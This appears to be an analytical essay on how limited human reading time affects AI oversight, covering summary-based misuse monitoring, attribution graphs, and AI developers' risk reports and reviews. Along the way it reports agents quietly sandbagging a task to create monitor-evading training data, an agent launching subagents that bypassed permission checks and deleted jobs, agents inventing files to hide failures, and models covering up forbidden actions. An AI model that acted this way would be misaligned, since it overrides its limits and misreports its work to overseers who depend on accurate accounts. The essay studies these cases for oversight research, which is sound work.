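1. A model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens including screenshots. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user. It writes a report on the overall pattern of use and cites representative interactions.
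3. The model also assigns the report a level of harm, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies. This decides which reports go to people.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it does seem to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

If a user has 300 interactions averaging 100,000 tokens each, reading them all at 238 words a minute would take nearly 1,600 hours. Reading a 300-token summary of each would take just under five hours, and reading a 500-word report would take about two minutes. Few remedies for limited reading capacity save this much time, and the reviewer can still go back to the originals.

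Anthropic's staff checked the first layer by comparing summaries with the interactions they described. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now two years old, wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. The worst real misuse it found at the time was advertising spam on online marketplaces.

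Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figures for the second layer. They call its reports highly reliable, but say that quality is harder to measure there because the reports contain more abstract inferences. They tested the harm ratings against the reviewers' final judgements, but reviewers seem to have opened the original interactions only after agreeing that a report looked bad. If a report looked innocent because it left out the harmful part, the reviewer would have had no reason to check the original, and the test would have counted the case as correctly cleared. Blair and Maron's lawyers also could not see what their searches had missed.

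### How losses compound

A detail that one layer leaves out can't reach the next. The chance that it gets all the way to the reader is therefore

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

where each *r* is the share of such details that survive a layer, out of those that reached it. Small losses stay small over two or three layers, but moderate ones soon become serious:

| Details kept at each layer | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
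|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

The person reading the report is in effect another layer. Suppose Anthropic's first layer keeps 98% of harmful details and the second keeps 80%, which is a guess. About 78% then reach the report. If the reader notices them only as often as the Microsoft participants noticed errors, 54% of the time, the reader catches about 42% of the original details. Perfecting the first layer would add less than one percentage point. Most of the possible improvement is in the second layer and the reader, and Sumers and colleagues publish no numbers for either.

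The calculation applies to a detail that occurs once. If 200 of a user's 300 interactions belong to a click farm, losing 2% of them means losing four, and the report will still describe the click farm. But if only one of the 300 is a request for help with a weapon, it will reach the report only if every layer of summary includes it. A summariser that looks for representative interactions might leave it out, though the instructions about harm should make this less likely. Hierarchical summaries are therefore better suited to finding patterns than single disasters, and random samples have the same weakness.

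Errors accumulate along with omissions. At the first layer's accuracy rate, about 12 of the 300 summaries would be too inaccurate to judge harm by, and the second model would be unable to identify them.

A summary also repeats any errors in the record it is based on, as the green ticks did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents hid their failures by inventing files, or by using a different source without saying so when the one they needed was unavailable. A summary of such an agent's own account would hide the failure too. Checking it against the raw log of actions, which the software around the agent keeps, would be more likely to expose the problem.

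Some summaries remove information on purpose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment of its models, describes how Anthropic shortens the remarks that its model Fable 5 makes between tool calls. A smaller model rewrites each passage of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase, to stop competitors from training their own models on the originals. Anthropic tested these paraphrases, along with its summaries of the model's reasoning, by training models on the resulting transcripts. Those models improved clearly less at coding and cyber tasks, while the results for biology were mixed. The summaries evidently discard information that is useful for training, though it may not be the information an overseer needs to find mistakes. Customers who want to follow what their own agents are doing also get the shortened version.

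### Three days with an unread notebook

The same Anthropic report describes an experiment in which researchers hadn't opened the notebook that contained the explanation they needed. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary on the report, describes the experiment in detail. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but would make a model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers didn't want. The agents shared the notebook and submitted their data to a program that scored it. The researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and followed their progress through the scores, the data and summaries.

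One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal, presumably because refined versions of old techniques also scored well. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the reason in the notebook.

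The scores didn't distinguish between polishing an old technique and inventing a new one, so studying them for longer wouldn't have helped. Reading the notebook did help, because the information was there in plain language, and the reader understood it and recognised that it mattered.

Limited reading capacity is a weak explanation for why this took three days. Neither commentary on the episode gives the notebook's length, but 20,000 words would take less than an hour and a half to read, and checking the new entries each day would take much less. Someone found the time as soon as there was a reason to. Habit seems a better explanation. The researchers could usually learn enough from a set of indicators, and the indicators looked fine. The models of rational inattention predict this behaviour.

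Still, limited reading capacity probably helped create the habit. Researchers who run many agents can't read everything the agents write, so they choose a few numbers to watch. Reading time also limits Anthropic's broader monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, automated filters pass about 50 agent runs a week to researchers for manual review. If these were as long as the average *Interlock* run, reading them in full would take 220 hours a week, the full working time of five or six people. A research team with that much to read needs a rule for deciding what to open. In this case, reading a few pages of raw notes each day would have taken little time and might have revealed the problem within a day. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends something similar, random samples of raw output rather than examples that the model has picked. A monitor that searched the notebook for refusals would also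 have taken little effort.

Another remedy would have been for the agent to tell someone. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic should even want a model to comply readily when asked to invent ways of making other models misaligned, and guesses that the episode was a failure of process more than of the model's values. On this view, an agent that objects to a task should be free to refuse openly. The agents wrote down what they were doing, but in a place where other agents were more likely to read it than people were. A message to the researchers would have saved them from searching for it.

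Someone did notice the slowdown, which gives Anthropic's position some support. Anthropic argues that agents couldn't seriously undermine safety research by withholding effort, partly because a severe delay would be obvious at the level of a whole project. Three days is fairly quick, and the lost work did not damage existing safeguards. But the argument is weaker for small slowdowns, and thezvi doubts that it covers agents that merely lack motivation. Finding the cause would also have taken longer if the first agent had left its reasons out of the notebook.

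In another incident in the risk report, researchers had no record of the agents' activity to read. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. People discovered the incident because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because, according to ai.rud.is, monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' activity.

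## Circuit graphs from interpretability research

A chain of thought can leave out whatever produced the answer, and an agent's log records only what the agent did. Interpretability researchers look for the missing information in the numbers the model computes to produce each token. Anyone with a copy of the model can recompute all of these numbers, but nobody can interpret them directly. An attribution graph turns a small part of them into a diagram of which internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. In Anthropic's 2025 work, an expert needed an hour or more to read the graph for a single token. Most prompts didn't yield a satisfying explanation, and even the good graphs left out much of the computation.

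### How researchers build a graph

The two main components of language models are attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. MLPs consist of artificial neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things, so a reader can learn very little from a list of active neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a substitute for the MLPs. Its units, called features, are trained to reproduce the MLPs' output while as few as possible are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

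For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one:

strength of link = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two

A feature's total input is the sum of the links into it. This is true only because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed, taking as given which tokens it draws information from. Where the substitute model fails to reproduce the original, they add an error node to make up the difference, but people can't interpret that node.

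The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. It rescales the links into each node to add up to 1, ignoring whether they excite or suppress. To score a feature, it multiplies the links along each path from the feature to the output, then adds the products. As an invented example, suppose "Texas" features supply 10% of the input to the output "Austin" directly. They also supply 30% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", which in turn supplies 50% of the input to that output. The score for "Texas" is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.25. Removing what scores low typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the links.

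People do the rest by hand. They label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it promotes, and they group features that have the same role. For instance, when a research model smaller than Haiku made an acronym from "Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

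### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised that the two cities go together. A transcript couldn't show which, because the model wrote only the answer.

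In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and a group of features that promotes the names of capitals then both push towards "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the direct link.

Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers had to test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave words that weren't capitals. They then swapped the Texas features for California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

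Some other findings matter more for oversight. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model working backwards from a target answer to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The model's written reasoning did not reveal this. They also studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant.

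### What one graph costs to read

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers can prune further, but they lose more of the explanation, as Ameisen and colleagues show for another acronym prompt. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

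| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader who read 236 nodes instead of 55 would get a noticeably fuller account, so more reading time helps here, up to a point.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. These times apply when the method works, and it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying account takes about six hours of expert reading. Anthropic gave a similar figure in 2025, a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. When Anthropic released its tools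 that May, it also published graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to examine them.

Each graph explains one token of output. The agents in Desai and colleagues' software tasks wrote about 148,000 tokens per run. At an hour and a half per graph, reading one for every token would take 222,000 hours, or 168 years at six hours a day and 220 days a year. Most tokens in a transcript are uninteresting, so there would be little reason to read a graph for every one.

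A more reasonable plan would be to read one graph for each tool call, at the token where the agent commits to the call. The average *Interlock* run has 42 tool calls. Reading their graphs would take 63 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for the whole transcript, and at the 2025 success rate would satisfactorily explain ten or eleven of the calls.

Even 63 hours is probably too low, because transcripts are much longer than the prompts in these studies. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and an average *Interlock* transcript has about 20 million. Researchers can build a graph outwards from the output and stop at a manageable size, but the graph would then probably leave out more of the influence on the output.

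However, the calculation counts every graph as new work, and some discoveries carry over. For example, a researcher who has found one of the biases that were active in every conversation doesn't need to find it again in the next transcript. How often discoveries carry over is unclear, since an attribution graph is valid only for its own prompt.

### What is missing from the graph

The main alternative explanation is that incomplete graphs, rather than human reading capacity, limit this kind of oversight. There is plenty of evidence that the graphs are incomplete, most of it from the researchers who invented the method.

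The substitute is an imperfect copy. In a small research model, replacing the MLPs with the largest substitute gave the same next token only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easy cases. Error nodes make up the difference, but they make the explanation less complete. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with jumbled capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

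Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by extending the method to explain attention.

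A graph that takes attention as given can miss mechanisms that are important for safety, such as one that Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuits Updates*. They took 129 two-option questions that Haiku always got right and added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, which lowered accuracy to 48.1%. A feature connected with refusing was stopping the model from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing that one feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

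Graphs also show only active features, but the important fact may be that a feature stayed inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku confidently invents a fact, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, but this method requires some idea of which prompts to compare.

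Finally, the substitute may reach the right output through different steps than the original. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in both and compared the effects, which were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

For a single graph, incompleteness therefore seems to limit overseers more than reading time does. Someone with unlimited time could study all the features that pruning removes, but would learn nothing from an error node. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their method would very probably miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem should reassure people only slightly. Reading time is the first obstacle to using graphs on whole transcripts, but overseers with enough time would still have only a large collection of partial explanations.

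### When the internals are short and complete

A much older set of experiments avoided both difficulties. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The shortest version was a fixed amount plus $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. This was the entire model, and people could read it in seconds.

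Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, and others saw only which facts about the apartment went in and what price came out. The formula used either two or eight facts. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

The formula did not account for how the number of bathrooms compared with the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom corrected this error less than people who could not.

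| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the overpricing less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing at the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd apartments | No significant difference |

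Seeing the short formula helped people guess what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments it didn't lead them to follow the model more closely, even though they would have done better on average by copying its predicted prices.

After the third experiment, the researchers suspected two causes. One was information overload, meaning that the displayed numbers might be distracting people from the apartment itself. The other was that the first two experiments asked people to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the short formula guessed the model's inflated price accurately, so they had it in mind when they made their own estimate.

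The fourth experiment dropped the guessing and used only the two-fact formula. Half the participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected less than those who didn't, as before. With the message, the difference was close to zero for one unusual apartment and not statistically significant for the other.

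This fits the overload explanation but doesn't establish it. A warning would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, including people who did so because they trusted a sensible-looking formula. The experiment also didn't vary how much information the formula contained. The evidence on quantity comes from the first two experiments, where people who saw the full eight-fact formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and had not registered it as a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

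The formula was only two lines long, so more reading time would hardly have helped. Pointing people to the right detail did help, and having them form their own view first apparently helped too. Fernandes and colleagues also recommend the latter for chains of thought. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an interpretability researcher would probably look at a formula more critically. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a perfect attribution graph would make its reader better at catching a model's mistakes.

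### Software that reads the graph

Automatic labeling is the most established way to reduce how much people have to read. A language model is given the passages that activate a feature and proposes a name for it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also used language models to score how interpretable the features were, and features from larger substitutes scored better. These scores help researchers choose between substitutes, but they don't show that any particular label is right.

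Researchers can check the labels of arithmetic features much more strictly, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. This exposed many mistakes in labels based on examples alone. One feature labeled "the sum ends in 5" in fact responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers have no comparable list of every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes in labels for features related to harmful requests would be harder to find.

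An AI agent could in principle take over the whole analysis, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI assistance might be necessary for longer prompts. Researchers would validate an agent's explanation the same way as a person's. If the agent reports that Texas features lead to "Austin", a program can suppress those features and check whether the answer changes, without anyone reading the graph. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running such tests, and an agent would have to do the same. But this test checks only the influences that the agent has reported. As with Blair and Maron's lawyers, good precision does not imply good recall, so an agent could pass every test and still miss the most important path.

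Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words without building a graph. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts present at an intermediate layer, based on how small changes there affect what the model goes on to write. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that treats different kinds of activity separately and discards most of those that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present this as early work. Such tests are most convincing when researchers already know what the step should be, as with Texas in the Dallas prompt.

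Anthropic has also trained Claude to write out its internal activity as readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter form and then rebuilds the input from it, so one check is how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. A close match would show that the text carries the information, but not that a person would interpret it correctly, since Puduppully and colleagues' small models got correct answers from gibberish.

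Anthropic has also trained models to answer people's questions about the models' own activity. Its introspection adapters, described in April 2026, train a model to report behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning, a late stage of training. Researchers can test these reports on models to which they have given a known quirk. Success on these tests is encouraging, but overseers mostly want to know about quirks that nobody introduced on purpose.

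All of these tools would cut the reading time from hours to minutes or less. But a sceptical reader could no longer follow each link and test it, which was part of the appeal of graphs. Someone who reads a fluent sentence about what a model was "thinking" has to trust the tool that produced it or find another way to check it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had similarly turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems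 that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, which makes monitors that inspect internal activity more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to find out why and explain it publicly.

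Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These reasons mostly concern urgency and what the methods can deliver, not the hours it takes to read a graph. But the new direction is also suited to scarce reading time, because a monitor that examines internal activity can run on every transcript and leave people only the flagged cases to read.

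Investigations are different because they often concern a single decision. If an agent has broken into someone's computer, learning why would justify six hours of expert time, or even sixty. The investigator's problem would be that the graph might not contain the explanation.

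## Company annual reports and AI risk reports

Investment firms pay analysts to read company filings, and an analyst who misses something can lose clients a lot of money. Annual reports therefore have attentive readers, unlike software licences, yet share prices have been slow to reflect even simple changes in the reports' wording. AI developers' safety documents have grown to a similar length, and a few specialists read them closely. Length has hindered these specialists less than redactions, missing evidence and faults that the developer had not yet discovered.

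### Changes that investors were slow to notice

American listed companies file an annual report called a 10-K. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, 2017) found that the median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, which takes three and a half hours to read. Much of the text repeats the previous year's, so an experienced reader may skip those parts.

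In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen used a program to compare companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' filings a year earlier. One of their four measures was

similarity = number of words that appear in both filings ÷ number that appear in either

which is the same calculation as the overlap between two document reviewers. They sorted companies into five groups by similarity. They then worked out what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their wording least and betting against those that had changed it most. After allowing for the returns such shares would normally earn, the strategy made roughly 0.3% to 0.6% a month. When they compared only the section in which companies list their risks, it made up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year.

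Prices barely reacted when companies filed the altered reports. They moved over the following months, as profits fell and some of the companies went bankrupt. The warning was public and a simple program could find it, so attention does seem to have been the binding constraint. An analyst who had spent an extra hour comparing the two documents would often have learned something. A cheaper remedy is to mark the changes, which spares the analyst from rereading the rest. (Profits like these also tend to shrink once researchers publish the method, so investors may be less lazy now.)

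Summaries are another remedy. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise the sections of annual reports in which managers discuss results, and transcripts of their calls with investors. The summaries were around three-quarters shorter. They made good news sound better and bad news sound worse, and their tone explained the market's reaction better than the tone of the originals did. The paper defines bloat as the share of a document's length that the summary removes. Companies with more bloat had less efficient share prices and larger gaps between what different investors knew. Bloat may not be the cause, since a company in a complicated situation has more to explain.

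This test also rewards a summary for capturing what investors reacted to. In *Lazy Prices*, the important sentences were the ones investors didn't react to, so a summariser could leave them out and still do well on the test.

### Writing for machine readers

Software now reads most company filings before people do, and people may never read some of them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues counted about 360,000 automated downloads of American company filings in 2003 and about 165 million in 2016 (*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, 2023). They also looked for signs that companies were writing for software.

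Their best evidence is how companies responded to a word list that two finance researchers published in 2011. Trading programs often judged a filing's tone by counting negative words, but general-purpose lists counted neutral accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. The 2011 list was designed for financial writing. After it was published, companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads cut back on its negative words, relative to words that only an older list counted as negative. A program using the new list would therefore have rated these filings as less negative even if the business had not improved.

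An AI developer could likewise learn which phrasing makes a model summarise its risk report favourably. There is no sign yet that any has done so, but machine readers have already affected what Anthropic publishes. According to ai.rud.is, the company withheld specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring from its August 2026 Risk Report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn them. That seems a reasonable precaution, but it means people reading the public version can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

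### Longer auditors' reports

Auditors read a company's books for its shareholders, and their published report used to be a short standard text. Since 2013, auditors of large British listed companies have also had to describe the main risks of error they considered. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no clear effect from this change on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality.

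Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) explain in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* that investors already knew about most of the risks because the companies had disclosed them earlier. Extra reading time would not have helped them. The longer reports may still influence the companies. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found that American investors reacted little to a similar rule, but that managers rewrote the footnotes that auditors had drawn attention to.

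### How long AI safety documents have become

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. The card for Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, was 232 pages long. In *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*, kingjinsight attributes this length to the card covering nine areas, each of which could have been its own paper. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months after the Opus 4.7 card, was 319 pages long.

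Risk reports add to the reading load. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company is 53 pages long, according to SolaScript's *Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published its first general Risk Report the same month, with a contents list that runs to page 102. The August edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and a new edition appears every three to six months.

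The reading times below assume 400 words a page, which is a guess, since many pages are partly charts.

| Anthropic document | Date | Pages | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 | 3.4 |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53 | 1.5 |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | At least 102 | 2.9 |
| System card, Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 | 6.5 |
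| System card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | 8.9 |
| Risk Report | August 2026 | 186 | 5.2 |

The five documents from 2026 would take about 25 hours to read, or four days at six hours a day. The table leaves out other Anthropic cards from the same months and everything from other developers. Still, one paid reader could keep up with several companies' published reports, though nobody could keep up with their transcripts.

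### Who reads them

Journalists have the least time to read risk reports and read them fastest. SiliconANGLE covered Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on the day it came out. The article described two categories of risk, the first including biological weapons and the second covering smaller hazards. The report's contents list gives misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first threat model and the automation of research, which Anthropic considers potentially catastrophic, as the second. Biological and chemical weapons have their own chapter. A few more hours with the document would probably have prevented the mistake.

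Most of the early coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in the fourth chapter. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the outside workers who rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught.

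Specialist commentators got further. One day after publication, ai.rud.is pointed out that hacking by AI models had no chapter or risk rating, yet had influenced the misalignment rating, the monitoring appendix, the rules on keeping customers' data and several lists of incidents. By combining these passages, ai.rud.is worked out that the incidents behind the raised rating had all occurred in a category of traffic of which monitors read only 0.2%, a connection that a reader of one chapter would have missed.

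thezvi read nearly all of the report, called it rough to get through, and apologised in advance for misreadings. The effort turned up a flaw in the argument. Anthropic wrote that its reasoning probably still supported a rating of "very low" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution. But it rated one component of the total, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low" by itself. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts. An AI model helped with the reading too. thezvi had initially found it reassuring that an outside tester's discoveries about the monitoring system were less severe than the weaknesses Anthropic already knew of, until Claude Opus pointed out that this was bad news about the known weaknesses.

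Anthropic also asked Claude to review the misalignment chapter before publication. According to The Next Web, an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. It judged the chapter largely faithful but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. And Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, though it could have published a general description.

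Reading capacity hardly limited this reviewer, and its access to the company's files let it compare the chapter with the evidence. But it had no authority, and it had an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

### When one competent reader is enough

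A single reader of a system card may be enough to discipline the AI developer, because that reader can publish what they find, whereas a few careful shoppers can't discipline a seller.

The day after Anthropic released the 319-page system card for Fable 5, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared a passage that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had found. It described new measures that made Claude less effective when people asked for help building competing large models. As Willison's title suggests, users would not be told. A day later, Anthropic noted in a changelog entry in the *System Card* (2026) that the previous text had described the initial version of these safeguards. The timing suggests that public attention may have contributed to the revision, though the entry doesn't establish this.

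If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular sentence, the chance that at least one of 20 readers does is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Real readers are less independent than this. Most journalists led with the same rating. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi decided to gloss over whatever had changed little since the previous cards. The investors in *Lazy Prices* seem to have missed changes in annual reports this way, and all 20 readers could miss a small edit in a familiar section for the same reason.

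Developers can make this less likely by listing their changes. The August report's introduction has a section on changes to Anthropic's safety policy since the previous report, including its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build them. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is harder to meet. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The Next Web and thezvi noted the change.

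People can't find a fact in a document that omits it, however many of them read it. The February report did not discuss the rating platforms as a source of risk, so the public could not have discovered the missing filters by reading it. Anthropic didn't know the filters were missing either. After finding the gap, it concluded that other problems of the same kind were more likely to exist, and lowered its opinion of its February assessment.

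### What METR found

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its reviewers have had more information than the public, and their findings show which problems a patient outsider could have found and which could be found only by asking Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. The reviewers had an unredacted copy of the report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look acceptable. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed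 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

In the spring of 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could be made to do so within three months. Three of them had originally thought this was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the reviewers worried that these employees had felt pressured by being singled out.

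| What the reviewers learned | Where they learned it | Could a careful public reader have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the 16 employees had changed their answers | Opus 4.6 system card | Yes |
| A condition in the 2025 report, that no other major developer uses Claude at scale, was missing in 2026 | Comparing the two reports | Yes |
| An automated check for training tasks that reward seeking power had failed to run on 4% of them | Private messages | No |
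| Anthropic's tests of whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had flaws in their method | Private messages | No |
| Training pressure on the 2025 models' reasoning was greater than Anthropic had thought | An investigation prompted by the reviewers' question | No |

The missing condition is the kind of change that *Lazy Prices* measured, and METR's summaries of the two reports show another. The 2025 report considered nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. The 2026 report considered eight, dropping leaks that sabotage the developer. There may be a good reason for the omission, but only someone who compared the lists would think to ask about it.

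Anthropic's sabotage report takes about an hour and a half to read, but METR's review of it took three weeks, most of which apparently went to checking claims and waiting for answers. The reviewers asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points, and its answers settled several of their objections. A longer report might have answered some of these questions in advance, but it would also have taken everyone longer to read.

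A second, harsher review that spring covered Anthropic's general Risk Report from February. METR (2026) found that the section on whether AI could automate research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. The reviewers said they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but they accepted it because of later evidence, including their own tests of the model.

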